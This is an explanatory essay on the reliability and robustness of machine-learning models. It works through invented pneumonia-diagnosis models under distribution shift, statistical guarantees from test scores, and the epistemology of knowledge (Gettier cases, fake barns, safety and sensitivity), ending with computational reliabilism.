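# Reliability and robustness of algorithms: why a model that is usually right may still not deserve trust

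## Reliability and robustness: what the words mean and how they come apart

An algorithm's reliability and robustness both bear on whether a person should accept its output as true. An algorithm is reliable if most of its outputs are true. It is robust if it stays right when conditions change in ways that could easily occur. Some philosophers hold that a good track record, properly assessed, is enough for trust, while others hold that high-stakes decisions also require robustness. This disagreement matters only if an algorithm can have one property without the other, and a small invented case shows that it can.

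### Two models with the same score

A hospital is choosing between two models, A and B, for diagnosing pneumonia from chest images. A model here is a trained algorithm that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a diagnosis. The hospital takes 95% of its images on scanner X and 5% on scanner Y.

Each model diagnoses 19,000 of the 20,000 images correctly, or 95%, but their errors are distributed differently. Model A is right on 95% of the images from each scanner. Model B is right on 99.5% of the images from scanner X (18,905 of 19,000) but only 9.5% of those from scanner Y (95 of 1,000).

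Now the hospital buys more machines of the second type, until each type takes half of the images. Model A still gets 95% right, but Model B falls to 54.5%, although its code is unchanged. The table also includes a third model, C, which becomes relevant later.

| Model | Right on scanner X | Right on scanner Y | Old mix (95:5) | Even mix (50:50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
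| B | 99.5% | 9.5% | 95% | 54.5% |
| C | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

Model B's success rate is a weighted average. If p is the share of images that come from X, the rate in percent is 99.5p + 9.5(1 − p), or 9.5 + 90p. It falls by nine percentage points for every ten-point drop in X's share. Model A's success rate is 95% for any value of p.

If every image comes from scanner X (p = 1), the formula gives model B an accuracy of 99.5%, comfortably above model A's. A hospital that could be certain of keeping only scanner X would therefore do better with model B, even though it is less robust. How much A's steadiness matters depends on how likely the mix of scanners is to change.

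Model B's 9.5% accuracy on scanner Y is oddly low. The question has two possible answers, so a coin toss would be right half the time, and a model that does far worse must be using something that tends to indicate the wrong answer. It is probably using a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but has nothing to do with why it is right. Suppose that images from X carry a mark in the corner mostly when the patient is ill, and images from Y mostly when the patient is well. A model that treats the mark as a sign of illness will be right about most images from X and wrong about most images from Y.

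### What a test score measures

Developers build a model like A or B from examples, called its training data. Each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the developers treat as correct. They hold back other examples, the test data, and use them only to find out how often the finished model is right. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2022), an international standard for AI vocabulary, requires the two sets not to overlap.

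Developers keep training and test data separate because of overfitting. A flexible enough model can match its training examples almost perfectly without learning anything that carries over to new ones. In the extreme case, which Grote, Genin and Sullivan describe in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, a deep neural network trained on pure noise will fit the noise very closely and then fail on the next sample. Success on training data is therefore weak evidence that a model will work on new data. Test data provide much better evidence, provided that the developers never looked at them while choosing the model. Strictly, they can use a test set only once, because picking the best of several models by their test scores already fits the choice of model to the test data.

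A model's accuracy is the probability that it correctly labels an example drawn at random from some source. Its score on a test set estimates this probability, with a margin of error that can be calculated using standard statistics. If a model's true accuracy is 95%, its score on a random test set of 2,000 images will be within about one percentage point of that figure 19 times out of 20.

Statisticians call the "source" of the cases a distribution, meaning the pattern of how often each kind of case turns up. The margin of one point holds on the condition that the test images and the images the model later receives come independently from the same distribution. This condition is usually shortened to "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed". The hospital's images met it until the new machines arrived. After that, the test score still correctly measured the model's accuracy under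 the old conditions, but not under the new ones.

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases developers used to train and test a model and the cases it is used on. In the scanner example, only the mix of images changes, and what pneumonia looks like on each scanner stays the same. Other shifts change the link between the evidence and the answer. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, imagine a model that predicts COVID-19 from symptoms recorded in 2020, when a dry cough and a lost sense of smell were clear signs of the disease. By the end of 2022, the virus had mutated and those signs were less common among infected people. A shift can also be deliberate, as with an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly to make the model get it wrong.

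The hospital could have caught the problem with model B in time by splitting the score by scanner. A test set of 2,000 images would hold about 100 from scanner Y, and model B would get nine or ten of them right. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the risk guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), mentions that accuracy measurements may include breakdowns of this kind. But someone has to think of splitting the score by scanner, and the test data have to contain images from both scanners. If the hospital had bought its first scanner Y after the test, no breakdown of the old score would have shown the problem.

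### Robust to what?

From here on, reliability means the share of a model's outputs that are true over a stated range of cases. The two models are equally reliable over the hospital's old mix, but model A is far more reliable than model B over the even mix. Calling model B "95% reliable" is therefore incomplete without naming the mix.

Robustness is how far a model's outputs, or its success rate, stay stable under stated changes to its inputs or conditions. A model that small or likely changes can tip into failure is brittle. Model A is robust to a change in the mix of scanners, and model B is brittle in the same respect. Nothing follows about how model A would cope with a third scanner, or with blurred images. Freiesleben and Grote build this relativity into their formal definition, along with the size of the drop that a user will tolerate, which should be smaller for clinical decisions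 than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers. (Whether robustness is then anything more than reliability over a wider range of cases is a question in its own right.)

The definition refers to outputs *or* success rate because outputs can change while the success rate stays the same. Suppose every patient is imaged on both scanners. Model A misdiagnoses about 5% of patients on each scanner, but not necessarily the same patients. If the two groups do not overlap, the model gives conflicting diagnoses to about 10% of patients, even though its success rate is 95% on both scanners. A stable success rate may be enough for an administrator who cares about the yearly total of errors, but a patient who wants the same diagnosis from either scanner needs stable outputs.

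A model can be reliable on the cases it has handled so far and still be brittle, as model B is. A model can also be robust but unreliable. Model C is right only 40% of the time, but its success rate is as stable as model A's because it is the same on scanner X, on scanner Y and on every mix of them.

Freiesleben and Grote hold that a model must do well on new cases from the original distribution to count as robust. A model that fails at this has more serious problems than a lack of robustness, they argue, and analyzing its robustness is meaningful only once its ordinary accuracy is sufficient. This is sound advice about when to test for robustness, and it rules out praising model C as "robust". But stability and success are still different properties, because Freiesleben and Grote's own definition measures change from the model's starting point, and model C stays at its starting point.

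Model C's stability is useful even though the model is usually wrong. Because the question is yes-or-no, anyone who knows that model C is right 40% of the time everywhere can reverse all its answers and be right 60% of the time everywhere. Reversing model B's answers on scanner Y would give 90.5% accuracy on those images, but only someone who had already found out that the scanner was causing the errors would know to do it.

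### What "trust" covers

Trusting a model here means accepting its output as true without further inquiry. A doctor trusts the model if she reads "pneumonia" on the screen and starts treatment. If she examines the image herself first, she is using the output as a reason to investigate.

Reliability and robustness concern only the epistemic part of trust, which is whether a model's output is fit to believe. Trust between people involves more. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Durán and Pozzi (2025) analyse trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", which may consist of goodwill, commitment or responsibility. Patients rely on a physician because she has the training to make accurate diagnoses. They also expect her to act in their interest and to answer for what she does, and they may feel betrayed if she lets them down, whereas nobody has grounds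 to feel betrayed by a car that will not start. Philosophers disagree about whether the extra factor can apply to an AI system at all, but that is a separate debate from the one about reliability and robustness. Even if a model passed every epistemic test, it could still be unclear who should answer for its mistakes.

Durán and Pozzi distinguish trust, which is an attitude of the person who trusts, from trustworthiness, which is a property of the person or thing trusted. Either can exist without the other. Their example is Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without any medical qualification before she was convicted of fraud. Her patients very likely trusted her because they lacked information that would have changed their minds. A hospital that has seen only model B's overall score is in much the same position.

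### Other meanings of the same words

Engineers were using the word "reliability" long before anyone applied it to machine learning, and they mean something else by it. NIST quotes a definition from *Trustworthiness — Vocabulary* (2022), published by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, under which an item is reliable if it can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". *Reliability*, an entry from the European Union's rail agency (ERA), uses the same wording for trains and adds that one can calculate reliability from observed failures, and can count running hours or kilometres instead of calendar time.

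The same model can be reliable in one of these two senses and unreliable in the other. Suppose each wrong diagnosis counts as a failure and errors occur at random. A model that is right 95% of the time then has about a 36% chance of getting through 20 images without a failure, and about a 0.6% chance of getting through 100. Few engineers would call that reliable. But if "as required" means only that the software returns some answer within two seconds, a model could run for years without a failure and be wrong about most patients.

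For robustness, NIST again quotes the international vocabulary: a robust system can "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". This is close to the sense used here, and the contrast between "given conditions" and "a variety of circumstances" is roughly the contrast between the hospital's old mix of scanners and all the mixes it might later have. But ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), a technical report on neural networks, uses "under any circumstances", which no useful model could satisfy, since its performance will always drop in some conditions. The 2022 AI vocabulary defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results", a definition repeated in a document from BIS, the Indian standards body. "Consistent" suggests stability and "intended" suggests correctness, so the word covers two properties that models A, B and C show to be separate.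 Readers therefore need to know which standard a writer is using to understand the claim that a product is "reliable".

The term "robustness analysis" can also mislead, because it comes from the philosophy of science and refers to a different subject. It is a method for scientists whose models all contain simplifications known to be false. In the 1960s, the biologist Richard Levins proposed treating one problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways (Houkes, Seselja and Vaesen, 2023). If they all lead to a similar result, the result probably does not depend on any one simplification. Levins described this as "Our truth is the intersection of independent lies". *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (Wimsatt, 1981) describes the broader practice of using several means of determination to "triangulate" on a single phenomenon or result.

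Michael Weisberg set out the method in 2006 in steps that Freiesleben and Grote summarise. The scientist gathers a sufficiently diverse group of models that predict a common result, looks for a structure they share, interprets that structure as a cause in the world, and concludes that, other things being equal, the result will follow where the structure is present. For example, many climate models differ in other ways but include warming by greenhouse gases, which supports the claim that these gases matter to the real climate.

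Robustness analysis checks one result across many models, whereas a robustness test in machine learning checks one model across many conditions. The word "model" also means different things in the two cases. Levins's models are simplified representations of a system, such as an animal population, and scientists study them to learn about that system. Developers of a diagnostic model want correct diagnoses, and they care whether its inner workings resemble lungs only if the resemblance improves the diagnoses.

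Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warned that people who confuse different notions of robustness may wrongly treat support for one as support for another. Suppose the hospital buys five models instead of one, and all five agree that a patient on scanner Y is healthy. Their agreement is an intersection in Levins's sense only if the models are independent. If all five learned from the same images, with the same misleading mark in the corner, they are not independent, and they agree because they all make the same error.

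Philosophers call a belief "safe" if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. This differs from the sense used in AI safety, which concerns harm. By the definition NIST quotes, a safe AI system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment under defined conditions. An app that misidentifies garden birds whenever the light is poor can leave its users with unsafe beliefs without endangering anyone.

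## Usually right versus knowing: the distinction in epistemology, 1963 to 2006

Philosophers proposed safety as a condition of knowledge after more than thirty years of argument about what makes a true belief knowledge. Nearly everyone in that argument accepted that a lucky guess is not knowledge. The harder question was whether a person can be right by luck while using a method that almost always works.

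### Justified, true and still not known

Around 1960, a popular definition of knowledge was justified true belief. On this definition, a woman knows that it is raining if it is raining, she believes that it is, and she has good reason to believe it. Verhaegh (2025), in *Justified True Belief*, traces the search for an exact definition to British debates in the 1940s and 1950s, though philosophers often trace the definition itself back to Plato. The nine English-language textbooks that Verhaegh examined, published between 1899 and 1959, contain few attempts to define knowledge, and many philosophers of the period thought that knowing and believing were separate acts of the mind.

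Bertrand Russell had already published a counterexample in 1948. As *Do Safety Failures Preclude Knowledge?* (Fett, 2018) retells it, a woman glances at a clock that reads five and believes that it is five o'clock. She is right, and she has good reason to rely on the clock, but it stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. A stopped clock with an ordinary dial is right for two of the 1,440 minutes in a day, and she happened to look during one of them. Her belief is justified and true, yet she does not seem to know the time.

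*Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (Gettier, 1963) set off the modern debate. In one of its two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he has never counted them. His conclusion is true, but for reasons that have nothing to do with his evidence.

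Gettier assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, as Smith is about Jones. He also assumed that a person who is justified in believing one thing, and deduces another from it, is justified in believing the second as well. Rejecting the first assumption would leave us with few justified beliefs about the outside world, because evidence about it hardly ever guarantees a conclusion.

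Smith reasons from a falsehood, so an obvious repair is to require that a person's reasons contain no false beliefs. Brian Skyrms's 1967 match case, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck*, challenges this repair. Pete knows that every Sure-Fire match anyone has struck has lit, and he concludes that the one in his hand will light too. But this match is the first defective one ever made, and friction cannot light it. As he strikes it, a burst of radiation happens to set it alight. Pete reasoned only from truths, including the matches' perfect track record, but he was right only by luck.

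### A reliable driver among fake barns

The stopped clock and the dud match are both faulty, but Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, described a case in which everything works. Henry is driving through the countryside with his son and naming things they pass, such as a cow, a tractor and a barn. His eyesight is excellent, he has a clear view, and the barn is real. He does not know that he has just entered a district full of papier-mâché façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He has not come across one yet, but he would mistake any of them for a barn. Goldman expected readers to say that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, and to take it back once they hear about the façades.

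The façades have little effect on Henry's overall record. Suppose he has identified 1,000 barns from the road, all correctly, and the district contains one real barn and 19 façades. When he points at the real one, his record becomes 1,001 out of 1,001. If he then called every façade a barn, he would still have been right 1,001 times out of 1,020, or 98%. Within the district, he would have been right once in 20 attempts, or 5%.

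Goldman argued that a person knows something only if he can tell the actual situation apart from any relevant situation in which his belief would be false. Sam knows that the woman in front of him is Judy only if he would not mistake her identical twin, Trudy, for her, at least where Trudy might well have been there instead. Henry does not know that he is looking at a barn, because the façades make it a relevant possibility that he is looking at a façade, and he cannot tell the two apart.

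Knowledge does not require the ability to avoid every possible mistake. Suppose Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that he sees a dog. He might also mistake a wolf for a dog, but he still knows that the dachshund is one, because he recognizes it by its long body and droopy ears, which a wolf lacks. A situation in which his belief would be false can undermine his knowledge only if it would look the same in the respects that produce the belief.

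In this paper, a process is reliable if it produces true beliefs in actual situations and would also avoid false ones in relevant hypothetical situations. This standard is stricter than requiring a high share of true beliefs. Three years later, in *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) used "reliable" in a sense closer to the ordinary one. He proposed a theory of justification, now called process reliabilism, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth, whereas wishful thinking and guesswork often lead to error.

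The theory has two parts because reasoning cannot reliably reach true conclusions from false premises. A process such as sight, which does not start from beliefs, must usually produce true beliefs. Reasoning and other processes that start from beliefs must usually produce true beliefs when their inputs are true, and those inputs must themselves be justified. Neither kind of process has to be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. A person also does not have to be able to show that her belief is justified. Someone who learned a fact from good evidence and has since forgotten the evidence can still be justified in believing it.

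Henry's eyesight easily passes this test, so his belief about the barn is justified as well as true. That is a serious problem for the simplest reliabilist account, which defines knowledge as true belief formed by a reliable process, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism*. It is less of a problem for Goldman, who said explicitly that a justified true belief may fail some further condition of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, in his 1986 book he required both global reliability, across the uses of a process, and local reliability, in scenarios related to the case at hand, for knowledge.

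The barn case also puts pressure on the word "tendency". Goldman left open whether a process's tendency to produce truth is its actual long-run frequency or its success in realistic situations that may never arise. People usually assume that the two figures are about the same, he wrote, and so have no need to choose. In Henry's district they are far apart. Describing the process more narrowly, as "identifying barns in this district", would give the low figure directly, but then someone has to say which description is the right one. Goldman recognized this difficulty, which philosophers now call the generality problem. If one describes a process so narrowly that it happens only once, its success rate is either 0% or 100%. (Which cases reliability should be counted over is a dispute of its own.)

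### Sensitivity and safety

Later philosophers tried to state what Henry lacks without using the word "relevant". They used the idea of a possible world, a complete way things could have gone. A world is close if it differs little from the actual one.

Robert Nozick suggested in 1981 that a person who knows something resembles a working thermometer, whose reading changes with the temperature. As Fett sets out the definition, a person knows that p by a method M if and only if:

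1. p is true;
2. she believes p by method M;
3. if p were false and she used M to settle whether p, she would not believe p by M;
4. if p were true and she used M to settle whether p, she would believe p by M.

The third condition, called sensitivity, includes the method because of cases like Nozick's example of a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well. If he had been ill, the family would have told her he was well to spare her feelings, and she would have believed them. She still knows that he is well, because she can see him, and if he had been ill, looking at him would have shown her that.

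In 1999 Ernest Sosa proposed replacing sensitivity with safety, the condition that the belief could not easily have been false. If B(p) means that she believes p, and the arrow □→ means "if this were so, that would be so", the two conditions are:

- sensitivity: not-p □→ not-B(p)
- safety: B(p) □→ p

These would be equivalent with an ordinary "if", but statements about what would have happened cannot be turned round in this way. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* illustrates this with an example from David Lewis. Suppose Olga would have gone to a party whether or not Boris went, but Boris stayed away because of her. If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone, but it is false that if Olga had not gone, Boris would still have stayed away.

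A belief is sensitive if the person would not hold it in the closest possible world where it is false, however far that world is from the actual one. It is safe if she is right in all close worlds where she forms it by the same method. Mary reads her temperature from a faulty thermometer that happens to show it correctly. In the closest world where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her belief is sensitive. But in other close worlds she reads the thermometer and gets a false result, so her belief is unsafe.

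Defenders of the safety condition disagree about how much error to allow. Timothy Williamson (2000) allowed none in any close case, and Sosa's condition is equally strict. Duncan Pritchard (2005) started from luck, counting a true belief as lucky if it would be false in most of the nearby possible worlds where the person forms it in the same way. He later required a safe belief to be true in most nearby worlds and in all of the closest ones.

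Henry's district shows how these versions differ, assuming he could easily have looked at any of the 20 buildings and that all these possibilities are equally close. If 19 of the buildings are façades and one is a barn, his belief is unsafe on every version. If only one is a façade, his belief passes Pritchard's 2005 test but fails Sosa's and Williamson's. On Pritchard's later version, its safety depends on whether looking at that façade is among the very closest possibilities.

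### The tests applied

The table adds two cases to the clock and the barns. One concerns a bus company and the other a bag of rubbish.

| Case | Is the belief sensitive? | Is the belief safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped clock | No | No |
| Barn façades | No, if a façade would have stood in the barn's place | No |
| Blue Bus | No | Depends on where the other buses were |
| Rubbish chute | No | Yes, according to Sosa |

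The clock is the easiest case. If the time were not five o'clock, the woman would still believe it was, because the stopped clock would still read five. Her belief is also unsafe, since she could easily have looked an hour earlier and been wrong.

In the barn case, Fett takes the closest world without a barn in front of Henry to be one in which he is looking at a façade. Henry would still believe he was seeing a barn, so his belief is insensitive. But suppose the owner would have left this field empty if he had not built the barn. Then Henry would not have believed there was a barn in it, and his belief would be sensitive, even with façades all around him. The belief is unsafe whatever the owner would have done, because Henry could easily have looked at the façade next door and taken it for a barn.

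The Blue Bus case is a standard example in discussions of legal proof. A bus hits a parked car at night and drives on, and nobody sees its colour. The Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in town, and an investigator concludes from this figure alone that one of its buses was responsible. Suppose she is right. If every company's buses are equally likely to cause such an accident, an investigator who always reasoned this way would be right about 80% of the time.

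A witness who saw the bus and identifies colours correctly 80% of the time, whatever the colour, has the same success rate as the investigator. But if the bus had belonged to another company, the witness would probably have said so, whereas the investigator would still have blamed Blue Bus, because its share of the buses would have been the same. Her belief is insensitive, and would be even if Blue Bus ran 99% of the buses.

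Whether the investigator's belief is safe depends on facts she doesn't know. It is unsafe if the other companies' buses use the same road, because one of them could easily have hit the car, but safe if their drivers were all on strike that night. Even then, it seems wrong to say that she knows. Vandenburgh's *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge* makes the same point about a stolen phone. Only Jake and Barbara were in the room, and men commit nine in ten phone thefts, so the owner concludes that Jake took it. If Jake steals habitually and Barbara is so rich that stealing has never occurred to her, the belief is safe, but it still rests only on a statistic about men. Sensitivity explains the investigator's failure better than safety does.

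Many philosophers nevertheless preferred safety because of Sosa's example of the rubbish chute. Sosa drops a bag down the chute of his apartment building and believes that it will soon be in the basement. If the bag had snagged, he would still have believed this, so his belief is insensitive. Yet people constantly rely on such predictions and count them as knowledge. Sosa argued that his belief is safe because a snag is so rare that it happens only in distant possible worlds.

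Even more oddly, sensitivity implies that a woman who can see her hands can know that she has hands but cannot know that she is not a handless brain in a vat. If she were one, her false experiences would still lead her to believe that she was not. Nozick accepted this result, and so accepted that a person can know one thing, know that it entails another, and still not know the other. Safety avoids the result because, assuming the actual world is roughly as it seems, a world in which she is a brain in a vat is very unlike it.

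### Objections to safety

Several philosophers have offered cases of knowledge without safety. Vandenburgh gives a version of one from Juan Comesaña (2005). Andy is having a party at his house and has asked Judy to invite people. He does not want John there, so he tells Judy to let him know if she invites John, and he will move the party. John meets Judy, introduces himself as Jack, and learns from her where the party is. Judy does not alert Andy, so he does not move the party. John seems to know where it is, since an honest and well-informed person told him. But he could easily have given his real name, and then Andy would have moved the party and John's belief would have been false.

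A defender of safety can deny that John knows, because John, like Henry, relied on a good source that a hidden arrangement nearly made misleading. The defender can also reply that John's method would have been different if he had been misled. Williamson distinguishes methods very finely, treating seeing a dachshund and seeing a wolf as different grounds for believing that one sees a dog. Similarly, being told by someone who takes one for Jack might be a different ground from being told by someone who knows one is John. But this reply could also imply that Henry knows, because seeing a barn would then be a different ground from seeing a façade. Williamson acknowledges that safety, like reliabilism, faces the generality problem.

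A belief can also be safe and true without being knowledge. If a hidden helper always sets a broken thermometer to the correct temperature, someone who reads it could not easily go wrong, but the thermometer is not measuring anything. This example does not refute the claim that knowledge requires safety. Pritchard and Sosa later explained knowledge partly through the knower's abilities. Vandenburgh instead replaces closeness with a causal test, on which a possible error in the causal link between fact and evidence rules out knowledge if it is likely or has actually occurred.

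**What counts as nearby?** The rubbish chute is a hard case for safety, the condition it was supposed to favour. Fett points out that a snag, though improbable, would take only a small change, such as a piece of the chute's wall coming loose. Pritchard himself insists that an improbable event can be close. A losing lottery ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently, which is why its holder does not know that she has lost before she hears the result. Pritchard answers that the belief about the chute is safe if a snag would take a significant change in the circumstances. Fett doubts that it would, so the dispute depends on how to measure the size of a change.

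Closeness is hard to define in terms of probability. If every possibility with some chance of happening counted as close, nobody would know much about the future. If only probable errors counted, small risks would add up. Take 100 independent predictions, each with a 99% chance of being true. Each would be safe on its own, but the chance that all of them are true is only about 37%, so a belief in the whole set would be unsafe. Williamson replies that safety is the absence of any close danger, which is not the same as a small risk. If a man is safe from being shot by each person who might shoot him, he is safe from being shot. Williamson also accepts that "close" is vague, which he says is to be expected because "knowledge" and "reliable" are vague too.

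Goldman had faced the same problem with "relevant". He asked whether a façade would still be a relevant possibility for Henry if the only façades were in Sweden, or if a single one had once stood there and was now gone. He was inclined to think that the meaning of "know" does not settle such questions. A vague condition can still give a clear answer in some cases, such as the stopped clock.

**Necessary truths cause a more technical problem for Sosa's formula.** A truth of arithmetic holds in every possible world, so a belief in it cannot be false in a nearby one. Suppose a student tosses a coin to decide whether to believe that 42 × 17 = 714 or that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. The coin lands on the multiplication, which is correct. Her belief is safe by Sosa's formula, although she was guessing.

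Williamson and Pritchard avoid this result by considering what else the method could have led her to believe. The coin could easily have picked the division, which is wrong, so she does not know the answer to the multiplication either. The same change helps with the barns. Henry's belief about a particular building, "that is a barn", is true in every nearby world if a barn could not have been anything else. But he could easily have said the same words about a façade and expressed a different, false belief. Safety now depends on how a method performs on neighbouring questions as well as on the one asked, so how demanding it is depends on which questions count as neighbours.

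**The last objection is that the argument for safety is circular.** Some philosophers who explain knowledge as success through ability ask why anyone should accept that Henry does not know, since he got it right by using good eyesight. Answering that he could easily have been wrong assumes that knowledge requires safety, which is circular if the reason for accepting safety is that it gives the right verdict about Henry. The verdict is also insecure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that small changes to the story, such as placing the façades too far away for Henry to have reached them, can produce strange and conflicting intuitions.

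Williamson's account allows some circularity. He never meant safety as a method for deciding who knows what, and he holds that our judgment about whether a person knows partly determines which cases we should count as similar. This makes his account hard to refute with a single example, but it also means that safety cannot settle a dispute between people who already disagree about whether Henry knows.

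Pritchard also defends safety with an argument about luck in general. Someone a sniper's bullet misses by a centimetre is luckier than someone it misses by a metre, because less would have had to change for the bullet to hit. If luck in general works this way, and knowledge excludes luck, safety has support independent of the barn case. Critics can reply that knowledge excludes only some kinds of luck, since a detective who finds a letter by accident can still know what it says. They would count Henry's luck in looking at the right building as harmless too, but would agree that the woman with the stopped clock does not know the time, because her clock is not tracking it.

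## Trusting an algorithm on its track record: test scores and computational reliabilism, from 2018

Under process reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a source that is mostly right. Developers can measure how often a model is right, so a good test score seems to justify trusting the model. However, the mathematical guarantee behind the score holds only under strict conditions.

### What a test score guarantees

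Suppose a developer tests a finished model on n new cases and counts each output as right or wrong. An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the chance that the score will mislead her by a margin of e or more:

P(|score − true accuracy| ≥ e) ≤ 2exp(−2ne²)

With 2,000 cases and a margin of three percentage points (e = 0.03), the exponent is −2 × 2,000 × 0.0009 = −3.6, and 2exp(−3.6) is about 0.055. The probability that the score falls within three points of the true accuracy is therefore at least about 94.5%.

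The margin for a model whose true accuracy is 95% was only about one point. Hoeffding's margin is wider because it holds for any true accuracy, and the developer does not know her model's. Halving the margin at the same level of confidence takes four times as many cases, because e is squared. For a margin of one point, she would need 18,000 cases.

Grote and colleagues point out that a guarantee of this kind holds only before the developer draws her test cases. At most about one in 18 of the test sets she might draw would give a score that is off by three points or more, but once she has drawn one, she can't tell from the score whether it is one of them. Her trust in the score is itself a case of process reliabilism, since she relies on a procedure that usually gives the right answer.

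The test cases must be independent. Suppose the 2,000 images come from 200 patients, ten from each, and the model gets all of a patient's images right or all of them wrong. The test then has 200 independent trials, so the margin grows from three points to about 9.5.

Reusing the test set weakens the guarantee quickly. If the developer tests 20 models and keeps the best, any of the 20 scores could be the misleading one, so the limit on the chance of error is 20 times as high. At a margin of three points, that limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. She would need a margin of about four points to regain her original confidence.

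Statistical learning theory, the mathematics of such guarantees, extends this reasoning to training, in which an algorithm searches a vast range of candidate models for one that fits the data. The richer the range, the more data the guarantee requires. Grote and colleagues write that developers of deep neural networks increasingly put no limit on the range, and that the theory then offers no interesting guarantee based on performance on the training data.

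Finally, the guarantee no longer holds after a distribution shift, such as the hospital's new mix of scanners, however large the test set is. With a million test images from the old mix, the hospital would have known model B's accuracy on that mix to within about 0.13 points, but its estimate for the new mix would still have been about 40 points too high.

### High accuracy can be cheap

Even an exact measure of accuracy may be a poor guide to a model's usefulness. If 2% of patients are ill, a model that outputs "healthy" for everyone is right 98% of the time. The table compares this model with a hypothetical screening model that has learned something about the disease. Both diagnosed the same 2,000 patients, 40 of whom are ill.

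| Measure | Share of... | Always "healthy" | Screening model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all patients whom the model diagnoses correctly | 98% (1,960 of 2,000) | 94.9% (1,898 of 2,000) |
| Precision | patients with the output "ill" who are ill | No such outputs | 27% (36 of 134) |
| Negative predictive value | patients with the output "healthy" who are healthy | 98% (1,960 of 2,000) | 99.8% (1,862 of 1,866) |
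| Recall | ill patients with the output "ill" | 0% (0 of 40) | 90% (36 of 40) |
| Specificity | healthy patients with the output "healthy" | 100% (1,960 of 1,960) | 95% (1,862 of 1,960) |

The useless model is three percentage points more accurate, but the screening model finds 36 of the 40 ill patients, with 98 false alarms.

Hoeffding's bound also applies to these finer measures, but with fewer cases. Recall depends only on the 40 ill patients, so its margin at the same confidence level is about 21 percentage points. A test large enough to measure accuracy well can still give a hospital only a very rough estimate of how many ill patients the model will miss.

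Precision also depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a clinic where 20% of patients are ill adopts the screening model without changing it, and the model's recall and specificity stay the same. Out of 2,000 patients, it will correctly flag 360 and wrongly flag 80, so its precision will rise from 27% to 82%.

*Dimensional Reliabilism* (Palermos 2023), a paper in the philosophy journal *Ergo*, argues that reliability therefore has several dimensions. Reliabilists usually call a process reliable if it leads to many more true beliefs than false ones. For yes-or-no questions, there are at least four ways to make that comparison, which correspond to the last four rows of the table. Palermos thinks epistemologists have mostly had precision in mind, because they ask whether someone knows a particular fact. But people also want to know most or all of the facts of some kind. A collector considering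 one painting needs precision, so that if she judges it to be a Picasso, it really is one. If she wants to buy every Picasso on the market, she also needs high recall.

Rapid COVID-19 tests show why the difference matters. In two studies that Palermos cites, the tests detected only 40% and 71% of infected people without symptoms, although their positive and negative results were mostly correct. Someone who looked only at how often the results were correct would have missed the tests' main weakness.

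Palermos also applies the distinction to the barn façades. In a district with one barn and 19 façades, Henry's precision is 5%, but his recall is 100%, because he would recognize the only real barn. He also rarely mistakes cows or tractors for barns. A reliabilist can therefore deny that Henry knows he is looking at a barn without calling his eyesight unreliable in general.

High recall can be as easy to achieve as high accuracy, since a model that outputs "ill" for everyone finds every ill patient. Palermos considers a similar problem with an imaginary cat detector that finds ten of 11 cats but also labels 90 other animals as cats. Its recall is 91% and its precision is 10%, and Palermos grants that it may not give anyone knowledge of most cats. Knowing most things of a kind may require precision well above chance, perhaps 70%, even if knowing that one particular animal is a cat requires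 more.

All four measures fit the definition of reliability as the share of true outputs over a stated range of cases. For precision, the range is the patients the model flagged, and for recall it is the patients who are ill. By Palermos's argument, the right range depends on what a person wants to know. A patient who has just got a positive result should ask about precision, and a health service trying to stop an outbreak should ask about recall.

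### Computational reliabilism

Philosophers who defend trust in algorithms on reliabilist grounds have generally asked for more evidence than a test score. In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) worked out the first full version of their position, computational reliabilism, for computer simulations. They were responding to a problem raised by the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a process epistemically opaque to a person if she does not know all of the elements that matter to its result, and essentially opaque if, given her nature, she could not know them all. A large simulation has far more steps than anyone could check, so if justification required checking every step, no one could be justified in believing the result.

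Durán and Formanek answer that people do not have to check every step. A researcher is justified in believing a result if a reliable simulation produced it, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow from Goldman, a reliable espresso machine that makes a good cup today will probably make another tomorrow, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine was luck.

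For Goldman, a process only has to be reliable, and nobody has to show that it is. Durán and Formanek accept this for a simulation's result, but they want researchers to give reasons for trusting the methods used to show that the simulation is reliable. For example, researchers cannot trust a simulation of residential segregation if its starting positions come from a faulty random-number generator. Each check may need a further check, and Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the checking ends.

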